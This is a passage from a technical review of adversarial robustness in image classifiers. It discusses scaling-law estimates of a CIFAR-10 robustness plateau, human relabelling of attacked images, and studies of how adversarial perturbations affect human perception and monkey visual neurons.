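If N and D are infinite, only E' is left. At an FID of zero, which means the synthetic images have exactly the same feature statistics as real ones, E' is 0.48, which converts to 89.8%. This is the source of the 90% plateau. With the images Bartoldson and colleagues actually had, E' is about 0.56 and the plateau is about 84%.

They also fitted the data with a simple power law in computation, which has no floor, and with a more complicated formula in which low image quality limits the benefit of adding images. The table uses their straight line to convert the losses they report for each fit into accuracies. "Real generator" means one with an FID of 1.76.

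| Fit | Real generator, 10²⁵ operations | Real generator, no limit | Perfect images, 10²⁵ operations | Perfect images, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 88% | no plateau | not modelled | not modelled |
| Main formula | 80% | 84% | 86% | 90% |
| Formula with a quality bottleneck | 79% | 85% | 84% | 87% |

Bartoldson and colleagues consider the three fits broadly consistent. The fits do agree for networks of the sizes tested, but they disagree about the plateau. The power law predicts that 10²⁵ operations on actual synthetic data would give 88%, while under the main formula no amount of computation could reach that figure with the same data. All three fits used networks whose loss was still well above the supposed floor, where a curve that flattens and one that keeps falling slowly look much the same.

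Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. The straight line gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the true relationship must bend somewhere, and nobody has trained a network to a loss near 0.48 to see whether it has bent by then. Loss also depends on confidence, not only on errors. The networks trained on softened labels, which set a target of about 91% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%. A network that met this target exactly would make no mistakes and still have some loss.

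The 10³⁰ figure is even less certain, because near a plateau a small change in the target accuracy greatly changes the computation required. Assuming perfect images, the main formula gives about 10²⁸ operations for 88% accuracy and about 10³¹ for 89%. The estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, is slightly above the formula's ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues equate 10³⁰ operations with about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. Under the formula, that computation would go toward training a network of roughly 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images. It is about four billion times the computation of the largest run used in the fit. The figure is best read as evidence that reaching 90% by enlarging WideResNets would take an impractical amount of computation.

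An earlier study supports that conclusion without assuming a plateau. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with different losses, attack strengths and training lengths, with and without a million synthetic images. Among the best networks at each level of computation, accuracy under AutoAttack grew as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. At that rate, going from 73.71% to 90% would take nearly nine more tenfold increases in computation, which also brings the total near 10³⁰. The match is partly luck, because the exponent is given to only one digit and its error could easily change the total by several factors of ten.

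### Larger experiments on ImageNet

The AdvXL experiments in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* used far more varied data. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers first trained on shrunken images with attacks of only one or two steps, then finished with a short period of training on full-resolution images with three-step attacks. Their largest datasets contain web pictures with captions instead of class labels, so they trained the network to match each attacked picture to its caption.

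The table shows vision transformers of increasing size (B, L and H). The robust accuracies are for a 20-step PGD attack at L∞ 4/255, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Network | Largest training dataset | Images seen in the first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
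| ViT-H | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

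On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With ImageNet-21K and a longer schedule, it added 2.2, so the larger network needed more data to be useful. Greater variety also helped without longer training: ViT-L gained 1.4 points when trained on ten times as many different images, with the total number of images processed held fixed. The final rows change several things at once, so they can't show how much each contributed.

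The billion-parameter version has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and scored 71.0% under AutoAttack, so attacks overturn about 15% of its correct answers, compared with 24% for the listed ImageNet leader. Its 11-point lead took about 12 times the computation of the previous best model, much less than the CIFAR-10 studies would suggest. The researchers saw no sign of saturation, but they didn't fit a formula with an error floor, and accuracy could still plateau at 85% or 90%, well above this model's 71%.

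### Quantity and curation of data

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models, most of them without adversarial training, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks changed colour and contrast, laid geometric patterns over the picture, added objects, applied noise and blur, or turned the picture into an artistic rendering. They used no gradients and had no perturbation budget. The score was the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

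Considered separately, ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in that share, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4-point drop. But large models usually have large training sets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the drop associated with ten times the data shrank to 0.46 points, while the drop associated with ten times the parameters was still 12.5 points. Comparing finished models can't fully separate the two effects, because the models also differ in architecture and training method.

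Data curation seemed to matter more than data quantity. The largest DINOv2 model, trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. A DINOv2 model about a quarter of its size did almost as well. The SigLIP models did slightly worse than the largest DINOv2, despite training on about 155 times as many images from the web. Many models trained on web images and captions did worse than their data size would predict, though more data almost always helped for a given architecture. DINOv2 also differs from these models in its training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curation.

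Zimmerli and colleagues also tested six people on images from ten easy classes, overlaid with a geometric pattern. Even with the heaviest pattern, the people stayed above 93% accuracy, while the best models were about 87% accurate. These results suggest that scale helps with visible disturbances too, but they are not direct evidence about the CIFAR-10 plateau. Zimmerli and colleagues propose testing their trends with gradient attacks next.

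### Method, architecture or benchmark

Every network behind the 90% estimate was a WideResNet trained with one recipe, so the floor could be due to the architecture or the recipe. The newest evidence shows that both can be improved. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compared a small vision transformer with the 267-million-parameter WideResNet that held the earlier record. With 50 million synthetic images and the same number of training epochs, the transformer had 71.31% robust accuracy and the WideResNet 70.69%. In the AdvXL experiments on ImageNet, a convolutional ConvNeXt beat a transformer at small scale, 54.2% to 52.5%, but lost at larger scale, 58.5% to 62.2%. A scaling law for one architecture may therefore predict the robustness of another poorly.

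Huang and colleagues also changed the training method. A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise, and in the process it learns internal features that describe what is in a picture. Besides using such a model to make training images, they added a term to the loss that pulls the classifier's features for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the original. This raised the transformer to 72.03% on CIFAR-10. The added term improved a WideResNet by 2.4 points with no synthetic data but by only about half a point with 20 million synthetic images, so it may provide some of the same benefit as more data.

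Single scores like these can't show whether a change lowers the floor or only approaches the same floor faster. To find out, researchers would have to repeat Bartoldson and colleagues' grid of sizes with transformers, and again with the new training method, using the same images. If E' didn't change either time, architecture and training method would be unlikely causes of the floor.

Huang and colleagues suspect that realism may not be the main reason synthetic images help, and they cite evidence that these images are easier to classify than real ones. If they are right, an FID of zero might not bring the improvement from 84% to 90% that the formula predicts. Researchers could test this by training on sets with equal FID but different difficulty.

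The benchmark may also limit robust accuracy. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that some robust error is unavoidable when some images could belong to more than one class. Even the best possible classifier gets a share of such images wrong, and this share is called the *Bayes error*. The minimum error is larger when the classifier must also give the same answer throughout a region around each image. Bartoldson and colleagues favour a similar explanation, because people also failed to recognize many of the images that their best model misclassified.

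To test whether the benchmark is responsible for the plateau, an experiment would fit the floor at several perturbation budgets and have people label the attacked images at each one. If the benchmark is responsible, the floor should rise and fall with the share of images that people no longer assign to the original class, and removing those images should remove most of the floor. Varying the budget alone would not be enough. Huang and colleagues' best transformer scores 91.7% at 2/255 and 72.0% at 8/255, but smaller attacks are easier to resist whatever causes the plateau.

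## What people see in the images that defeat the best classifier

Under AutoAttack, the leading CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and the benchmark counts all of them as errors. Some may be invalid adversarial images, in which people no longer see the labelled class either. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues had people label all 2,629.

### How the relabelling worked

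Three members of the research team classified the images in batches of 100, at home or in their offices, over several days. For each image they picked one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or high. A web page showed the attacked image first and then the clean original, which they classified in the same way. It also displayed a running score, including how often the person's answers had matched the network's. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images, with instructions much like those given to the people.

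On average, the three people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each was at least 21% less accurate. GPT-4 got 44.12% of the attacked images right.

To make these results comparable with robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also be right about the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. This gives an average human accuracy of 90.46%, which they compare with the plateau in their scaling law. That is equivalent to 9,046 of the 10,000 images. Subtracting the 7,371 leaves 1,675, so people could still name the original class in 64% of the 2,629 images that defeated the network.

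The 90.46% figure needs some care, because the method credits people with all of the network's successes. They can't score lower than the network, and they score higher if they get a few of its failures right. A rater who chose classes at random would classify about 263 of the 2,629 images correctly and score 76.3%. GPT-4 scores 85.31%, but Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it more robust than their network, since they computed the attacks on the network and not on GPT-4. The 64% is better evidence than the 90.46%, because it comes from people's own answers and is far above the 10% expected from guessing.

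### Valid, deceptive and ambiguous images

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the correct class, or if one chose it with high confidence. One correct answer given with low confidence was not enough, because it could have been a guess, but two were, because raters were often right even when they reported low confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up 28% of the network's failures and 7.3% of the whole test set.

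About 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 284, are *deceptive*, meaning that the network and most participants gave the same wrong answer. In one example a cat looks like a bird, and in another a deer looks like a dog, though the original images have no such features. *Ambiguous* images show no clear object. One comment after the study described the attack as blurring part of the object into the background.

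Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing the invalid images from the benchmark. The table shows the effect, with the human counts calculated from their percentages.

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Images the network gets right | 7,371 (73.71%) | 7,371 (79.49%) |
| Further images people get right, on average | 1,675 | 1,574 |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |
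| Gap between people and network | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

The human score rises largely because the same answers were used both to sort the images and to score the people, so the sorting removed images that these raters had mostly got wrong. On the 727 invalid images, they averaged about 101 correct answers, or 14%, which is little better than guessing. A fairer estimate would use one group of people to sort the images and another to measure human accuracy.

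Invalid images account for some of the gap between the network and 100%, but almost none of the gap between the network and people. Removing them hardly changes the gap with people because that gap depends only on images that people get right and the network gets wrong. The removal takes away about 101 of these 1,675 images, but it also reduces the total number of images, and the two effects nearly cancel. The network's score rises from 81.5% to 82.4% of the human score.

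The reduced test set would also be poor for ranking models. The 727 images are all failures of this one network, so removing them can only raise its score. Another network might withstand attacks on some of them and would lose credit for doing so. Attacks on that network would also produce invalid images elsewhere in the test set. Each network would therefore need new human labels, unless researchers could design attacks that produce only valid images, as Bartoldson and colleagues recommend.

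Another option is to score the deceptive images against the human label. The network would then get credit for about 284 answers that match what most raters saw. If the benchmark dropped only the other 443 invalid images, the network would score about 80.1%.

Invalid images may also affect training. In one example, the weaker ten-step attack used in training changed an image of a horse so that people could see a horse, a dog or a mixture of the two. The label was still "horse", so training on such an image teaches the network to ignore a change that people can see. Bartoldson and colleagues call this result preliminary and have not measured how common such images are.

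### How the design affects the human estimate

The assumption about the 7,371 images makes the human score too high, because people make mistakes even on easy pictures. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) paid online participants to label clean CIFAR-10 images that a network had classified correctly, and the participants were right 93% of the time. At that rate, people would get about 516 of the 7,371 wrong, which would lower the human estimate from 90.46% to 85.3% and narrow the gap to 11.6 points.

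Using the researchers as raters probably raised the score too. They knew the dataset and that the images came from attacks, and the running score could help them learn what the attacks tend to do. Expecting a trick may also have lowered the score somewhat, by making them doubt clear pictures. With only three people, the average is imprecise, although all three did much worse on the attacked images.

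The count of 727 invalid images also depends on the number of raters. An image is valid if one person gives a confident, correct answer, so adding raters under the same rule could lower the count but not raise it. But the rule also accepts images that two of the three people got wrong, so requiring a correct answer from most of the people would make more images invalid.

The attacks targeted the network, not the people, which again favours the people. For the same reason, 7.3% probably underestimates the share of test images that an attacker could make invalid within the budget. AutoAttack searches for images that the network gets wrong, so it may pass over another version of the same picture, equally close to the original, that people would also get wrong.

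The network misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, since its clean accuracy is 93.68%. Croce and Hein define an adversarial image only for a picture that the model first classifies correctly, and AutoAttack normally skips the rest. It would have left these 632 images unchanged, so for each one the raters would have seen the same picture twice.

People also got some of the originals wrong. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, they classified about 89% of the originals correctly and made about 300 errors. If it is a proportion, they classified about 85% correctly and made about 400 errors. They made about 950 errors on the attacked versions, so 30% to 40% of that number would probably have occurred without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the whole human error of roughly 10% to invalid images made by the attack, but the attack itself probably accounts for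 about six points of that 10%.

Including the 632 unchanged images also makes the attack look weaker than it was. If people did equally well on both showings of these images, and the drop is in percentage points, then the whole drop came from the other 1,997 images, where it would be about 33 points instead of 25.

Most of these corrections would shrink the gap, so 17 points is close to the largest gap this study can support. But people would still do better than the network overall unless they misclassified at least 1,675 of the 7,371 images it gets right. That is an error rate of 23%, more than three times the online participants' 7% on clean pictures.

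Part of the gap doesn't depend on those 7,371 images. Of the 1,675 images that people got right and the network got wrong, the network had misclassified at most 632 before the attack. The rest, at least 1,043, are sensitivity errors caused by the attack, and they make up over a tenth of the test set.

### Perturbations designed to mislead people too

AutoAttack misled the raters only as a side effect, but Sharif and colleagues tested perturbations meant to mislead people as well as networks. They divided 399 online participants among three studies, each using a different norm, and showed each person only one kind of image: clean pictures, pictures with an ordinary attack, or pictures altered to fool people too. Each person labelled 25 pictures and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The attacks had to fool two robust networks by Mądry and colleagues, one for CIFAR-10 and one for MNIST's handwritten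 digits.

For CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues used the *structural similarity index*, an automatic measure of how alike two images appear, to control how different the images looked. In the L∞ study, they ran PGD and adjusted the image after each step, making it more similar to the original for the ordinary attack and less similar for the misleading one. For the digits, a team member made the misleading versions by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. The size of each edit is its L0 norm, the number of pixels changed.

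| Size of the change | Images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Accuracy when the change was meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| L2 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L0, 4 to 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |

An L∞ change of 0.1 (about 25/255) is about three times the leaderboard's L∞ budget, and an L2 change of 6 is twelve times its L2 budget, so the accuracies in the table can't be applied to the benchmark. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool people at all.

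The difference between the last two columns is still relevant because the images that Bartoldson's team relabelled all came from an ordinary attack. In the L∞ study, both kinds of attack had the same limit and targeted the same network, but human accuracy was 43 points higher under the ordinary attack than under the other. A researcher who had tried only the ordinary attack would have concluded that people cope fairly well with changes of up to 0.1. Nobody has compared the two kinds of attack at 8/255, so it is unclear how much lower human accuracy could go at that limit.

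The confidence ratings suggest people failed in different ways. On the misleading L∞ images, average confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04, so people were often unsure what they saw, as with ambiguous images. On the edited digits, it averaged 4.19, not much below the 4.47 for clean ones. People were sure they saw a different digit, as with deceptive images.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that deceptive images are not peculiar to Bartoldson's WideResNet. In his reply to the critics of "Ensemble everything everywhere", Fort describes showing a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled his ensemble classifier within the benchmark's budget of L∞ 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience made the same mistakes as the classifier, taking a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. Fort chose the two pictures himself, so they can't show how often this happens.

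### Noticing a change and seeing another class

People can notice that a picture has been altered and still see the same object in it. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested only whether people notice the alteration. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 images of birds (224 × 224 pixels), made up of ten original photographs and four attacked copies of each, with L∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants decided whether each image had been altered.

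People nearly always missed the changes at 1/255. They spotted more than half at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. The low detection rate at 1/255 suggests that they were not answering "altered" every time, even though four-fifths of the pictures were altered. They had seen examples beforehand and were looking for changes, so casual viewers would probably notice fewer.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too visible to count as successful adversarial attacks. This makes sense if the attack needs to go unnoticed by a human operator. But a person can still recognize a sparrow under faint speckling, so a classifier that changes its answer has still made a sensitivity error.

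The two kinds of result are therefore compatible. People noticed most perturbations of 8/255 in the bird survey, while only 7.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images were invalid at the same budget. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the bird photographs have 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image and the attacks targeted different networks. A small image also gives people less detail to rely on when an attack damages part of the object. Conversely, an image can change class without looking altered, since a person who sees only the finished picture of a dog may have no reason to suspect that it used to be a horse.

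### A protocol for larger human studies

*SCOOTER*, by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), offers a standard procedure for testing attacked images on people. They designed it for *unrestricted* attacks, which have no pixel-norm budget and may recolour a wall or redraw part of a scene. Without a budget, there is not even a rough guarantee that people will see the same thing, so their definition of a successful attack includes human judgments. One condition is that the class people choose most often must be the same for the altered image and the original. This would exclude the deceptive CIFAR-10 images. The model must also have classified the original correctly, which would exclude the 632 early errors.

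The procedure itself measures a third condition, whether the altered images look as real as the originals. Participants first take a colour-blindness test and must pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rate 50 unaltered and 50 attacked images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with six attention checks included. Each person sees a random selection, so few see both versions of a picture.

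An attack passes only if the average rating of its images is within 0.2 points of the average for real ones. Fazlija and colleagues use an *equivalence test*, which assumes that the two averages differ by more than 0.2 points unless the data rule that out. The usual test for a difference would be unsuitable because a small or careless study can miss a difference that exists.

Experiments with 346 participants in total tested six published attacks on a robust ImageNet network, and none of the attacks went unnoticed. Even the least noticeable one produced images that people rated 1.1 points less real than the originals, and it fooled the network on only 8% of the pictures. The attack that fooled the network most often, on 92%, had the lowest realness rating. These attacks had no norm limit, and they generally had to make changes that people could easily see in order to fool the network.

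Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could replace the human raters, at about $5 per attack instead of £215. For four of the six attacks, GPT-4o rated about nine-tenths of the altered images negatively. For the least noticeable attack, it rated only 29% negatively, and its average rating was positive while the human average was negative. GPT-4o may be useful for rejecting obvious failures before paying human raters, but not for confirming that an attack is imperceptible.

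The rating scale doesn't record what people think the picture shows, so a repeat of the CIFAR-10 study would need a different question. It could still use the screening, attention checks and random assignment, and it should include images that the network got right. For example, 50 people could each label 100 images from a random sample of 500 of the 7,371, giving every image ten labels. If people got about 5% of them wrong, the sampling error would be about one percentage point. The study would be about the size of one SCOOTER experiment, and it would replace the assumption behind the 90.46% with a measurement.

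## Perturbations from robust networks that change human percepts and neural responses

AutoAttack made some CIFAR-10 images invalid only as a side effect of fooling the network. Several groups have instead used networks to look for perturbations that change what people see or how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond. Their results depend heavily on whether the network was adversarially trained.

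### Attacks computed on ordinary networks

Elsayed and colleagues influenced people's choices with an attack on ten networks at once. They showed each photograph briefly, then flashed black-and-white noise ten times to interrupt further processing. Their 38 participants then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, some photographs carried the same perturbation upside down, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the control.

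An upright perturbation might cause errors just by covering the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which the photograph itself favoured neither answer. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With no time limit, they chose which looked more like a cat or, in other blocks of trials, more like a truck. At an L∞ budget of 2/255, people picked the copy perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time.

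The human preference grew with the perturbation budget and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance over budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. The perturbations could sway close comparisons, but people still made few mistakes when naming the object in a single picture, even at 16/255.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) claimed a closer match between people and networks. Most of their experiments used *fooling images*, patterns of stripes, blobs or static that look meaningless but that a network confidently assigns to a class. They asked people to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label. People chose that label over a random alternative 74% of the time. When choosing among 48 labels, 88% of people did better than chance. The experimenters asked another group only what each picture was, and 90% of that group did better than chance.

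*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed these data and found the agreement much weaker than it sounds. Someone guessing among 48 labels on 48 images would match the network about once, so people with two or more matches were counted as agreeing with it more than chance, as were half of those with exactly one. Under this rule, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. The participants matched it on about 10% of the images on average, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 matched it on as many as half.

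Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternative labels more plausible. For an image of a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, from 49.8% with random alternatives, and was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People could apparently use a colour or a curve to rule out unlikely labels, but they couldn't tell which of the likely ones the network had chosen, even though it had chosen from 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence.

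Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. In one experiment, people chose between the network's first and second choices of label, and 91% of them still tended to prefer the first. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network's second choice isn't necessarily the label people find hardest to reject. They also made fooling images that look like static, and people agreed with the network on these no more often than chance, so the result depends on the kind of image as well as the labels.

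### Robust networks as guides

The networks in these experiments had ordinary training, so the small effects might be due more to the networks than to human perception. Gaziv and colleagues tested this in 2023 with four versions of the network ResNet-50. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Each served as a *guide*, the network whose gradient determines the perturbation.

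The starting photographs came from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, PGD produced a *disruption*, which pushed the guide away from the original category in whatever direction worked best, and eight *targeted* perturbations, each pushing the guide towards one of the other categories. The L2 limits ranged from 0.1 to 50, but the main analysis used only those up to 30.

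The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and then clicked one of nine category buttons. The buttons changed places on every trial. Gaziv and colleagues mixed in trials with a plain blue circle or triangle to estimate how often each person clicked carelessly, and used the estimates to correct the results.

Disruptions of length 30 changed about 90% of people's reports when they came from the guide trained at a budget of 3, but had very little effect when they came from the ordinary guide. The guide trained at a budget of 1 was much less effective than the one trained at 3, and the guide trained at 10 needed somewhat larger perturbations to have the same effect. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect did not depend on hurrying people.

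The 90% figure alone doesn't show that people saw a different animal, because people clicking at random on unrecognizable pictures would also have missed the original category eight-ninths of the time, or 89%. The targeted perturbations provide that evidence, since at length 30 people chose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from random clicking.

As a baseline, Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a real picture of the target category, up to the same L2 limit. The blending had no noticeable effect on people's choices. Two ImageNet photographs are typically so far apart that an L2 limit of 30 allows a blend with only about 23% of the second picture.

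The starting picture mattered little. The success rate was 51% for pictures of the same nine categories from another source, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for pure noise, although some of the pictures made from noise were unconvincing. Gaziv and colleagues could also aim for animals outside the nine categories by averaging the guide's internal features over 60 example pictures of the new animal and moving the photograph's features towards that average.

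Participants had no "none of these" button, so some may have chosen the least bad label for a strange picture. Dujmović and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in the fooling-image experiments. The problem is less serious here because the original category was always one of the nine choices and should have been a strong alternative.

Perturbation size can't explain the difference between ordinary and robust guides. The table compares the experiments, converting L∞ budgets with ε√n.

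| Guide | Greatest possible L2 length | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, L∞ 32/255 | About 50 | 63 or 71 ms | Error rate 4 to 9 points above the control |
| Ordinary networks, L∞ 16/255 | 28 | Unlimited | Few errors in naming single pictures |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, L2 30 | 30 | 200 ms | Very little |
| Robust ResNet-50 trained at L2 3, L2 30 | 30 | 200 ms | About 90% of reports changed |

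### Shared directions and different boundaries

A random change of length 30 leaves people's answers stable, and so does one computed with an ordinary network. With a robust network, Gaziv and colleagues could find a direction that changed most people's answers from almost any starting picture, although they had not fitted the network to any data from these experiments. The robust network and the human visual system must therefore be sensitive to some of the same directions in image space.

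Perturbations in the same direction can change both a network's answers and people's, but at different lengths. People needed perturbations about twice as strong as Gaziv and colleagues' surrogate network did to reach the same rate of disruption. If the surrogate stops answering "dog" when the perturbation reaches a length of 10, and people stop at 20, the network makes a sensitivity error at every length in between.

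Some of this twofold gap may come from the method. The surrogate has the same architecture and training photographs as the guide, so the guide's perturbations probably work better on it than on a person. A robust network of a different design would be a fairer surrogate.

Using a network as the guide also limits what the experiment can find. PGD follows the guide's gradient, so it finds changes that affect the guide and would miss a change that people see clearly but that does not affect the guide. The results therefore give no estimate of invariance errors. Reznik and colleagues argue that partial correspondence between two systems is enough for this kind of transfer, and they test the category boundaries directly, using images on which robust models disagree.

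Adversarial training constrained the guide network's labels only for perturbations up to length 3, a tenth of the length that altered human percepts. A network trained to keep its labels unchanged for all perturbations up to length 30 would have had to keep labeling many pictures "dog" that people call cats. The result from Gaziv and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to train ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 30.

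The result also does not show that people are vulnerable at leaderboard budgets, because the longest change allowed on ImageNet is only about a fifth of 30. If people recognize a cat in an altered picture, the human label has changed, so "cat" is not necessarily a mistake.

Cruder edits can also change a person's answer within the same limit. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that above an L2 length of 20, pasting in an object is enough to fool people. If the pasted patch differs from what it covers as much as two typical photographs differ, a limit of 30 is enough to replace about 5% of a picture, a square of roughly 52 × 52 pixels. Gaziv and colleagues' baseline blended whole pictures, so it didn't test pasting. But a small pasted cat would leave the original dog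 in view, and people might still report the dog.

Guides trained against L∞ perturbations were significantly weaker at steering people towards a chosen category than those trained against L2 perturbations. The models on the ImageNet leaderboard were trained against L∞ perturbations, so the 60% success rate may not apply to them.

### Sensitive neurons in monkey visual cortex

Guo and colleagues had already found neurons in a monkey that were sensitive to such perturbations, so Gaziv and colleagues had reason to expect that people would be sensitive too. Guo and colleagues recorded from the *inferior temporal cortex* (IT), the last stage of the brain pathway that recognizes objects, which they compare loosely to the layer of a network just before the class scores. Each of their 21 recording sites surrounded one electrode, which can pick up signals from several neighbouring neurons.

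They defined the sensitivity of site i, in units of its normal variation, as

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big].$$

Here r_i(x) is the site's response to image x, and σ_i is the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered images. A sensitivity of 1 means an attack typically shifts the response by one standard deviation. The same formula works for a unit in a network, so sites and units can be compared.

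No one can compute the gradient of a monkey's neuron, so Guo and colleagues attacked a model of the neurons and improved it day by day:

1. Take a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 2 and add a layer that predicts the responses of the 21 sites.
2. Use PGD to find, for each site, a perturbation that should raise or lower its response as much as possible.
3. Show the monkey the original and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, and count the electrical spikes at every site.
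4. Retrain the model on these recordings and return to step 2 the next day with new images.

The procedure took six days, and the effect of a perturbation of length 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. The guides in the human experiment were not tuned to its participants in this way. If tuning them to human answers gave even part of that gain, the twofold gap between people and the surrogate could shrink considerably.

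In an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks shifted the units by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, consistent with the usual view that biological vision is more robust. However, units in two robust networks, both trained at a budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The measured sensitivity of the IT sites is a lower bound, so a better attack on the monkey could only strengthen this finding. The attacks on the networks were white-box and used 100 random starts.

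Many IT sites respond strongly to some categories and weakly to others, but small perturbations could reverse these preferences. On average, a perturbation of about length 4 raised the response to an image from a site's least preferred category to the level of its most preferred. At length 10, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second for the perturbed images, compared with 216 for unaltered images from their most preferred categories. The perturbed images usually didn't look like members of the most preferred category.

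People could hardly see the smallest perturbations. In a separate test, 50 online participants saw two pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical. They detected perturbations of length 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They were paying attention, since they got 97.4% right when the two pictures were obviously different.

Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, because perception seems robust while the neurons underlying it are so sensitive. They offer two possible explanations. Primate object recognition may be less robust than it seems, and nobody has yet attacked it well enough to find out. Or the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many IT neurons or by further processing in a later area.

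### Why sensitive neurons need not mean sensitive behaviour

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, deny that there is a paradox, arguing that the results are puzzling only if IT uses a sparse code for object categories, in which a few neurons carry the information. If the information is spread over a large population, an attacker can drastically change one neuron's response without affecting what the animal sees. They add that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

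For example, suppose the brain distinguishes dogs from cats by averaging 1,000 sites, each of which responds one standard deviation more strongly to dogs. The decision boundary is halfway, so the average must fall by 0.5 standard deviations before the brain classifies a typical dog as a cat. Lowering one site by 5 standard deviations lowers the average by only 0.005, a hundredth of that amount. But a perturbation that lowered every site by slightly more than 0.5 would change the answer, although no single site would look very sensitive.

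Behaviour depends on how far an attack can move the whole population in the direction that the rest of the brain uses to make the decision. Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time, so this can't be determined from their measurements. For the same reason, finding that a robust network's units are less sensitive than IT sites doesn't show that the network's answers are more stable than a monkey's.

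In their comment, Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the perturbations didn't fool the monkey, but it only had to keep its eyes on a dot and never reported what it saw. They give a reason not to infer fragile perception from fragile neurons, but no evidence that perception is robust. They recommend judging models more by behaviour and recording from more neurons at once.

### Steering groups of neurons

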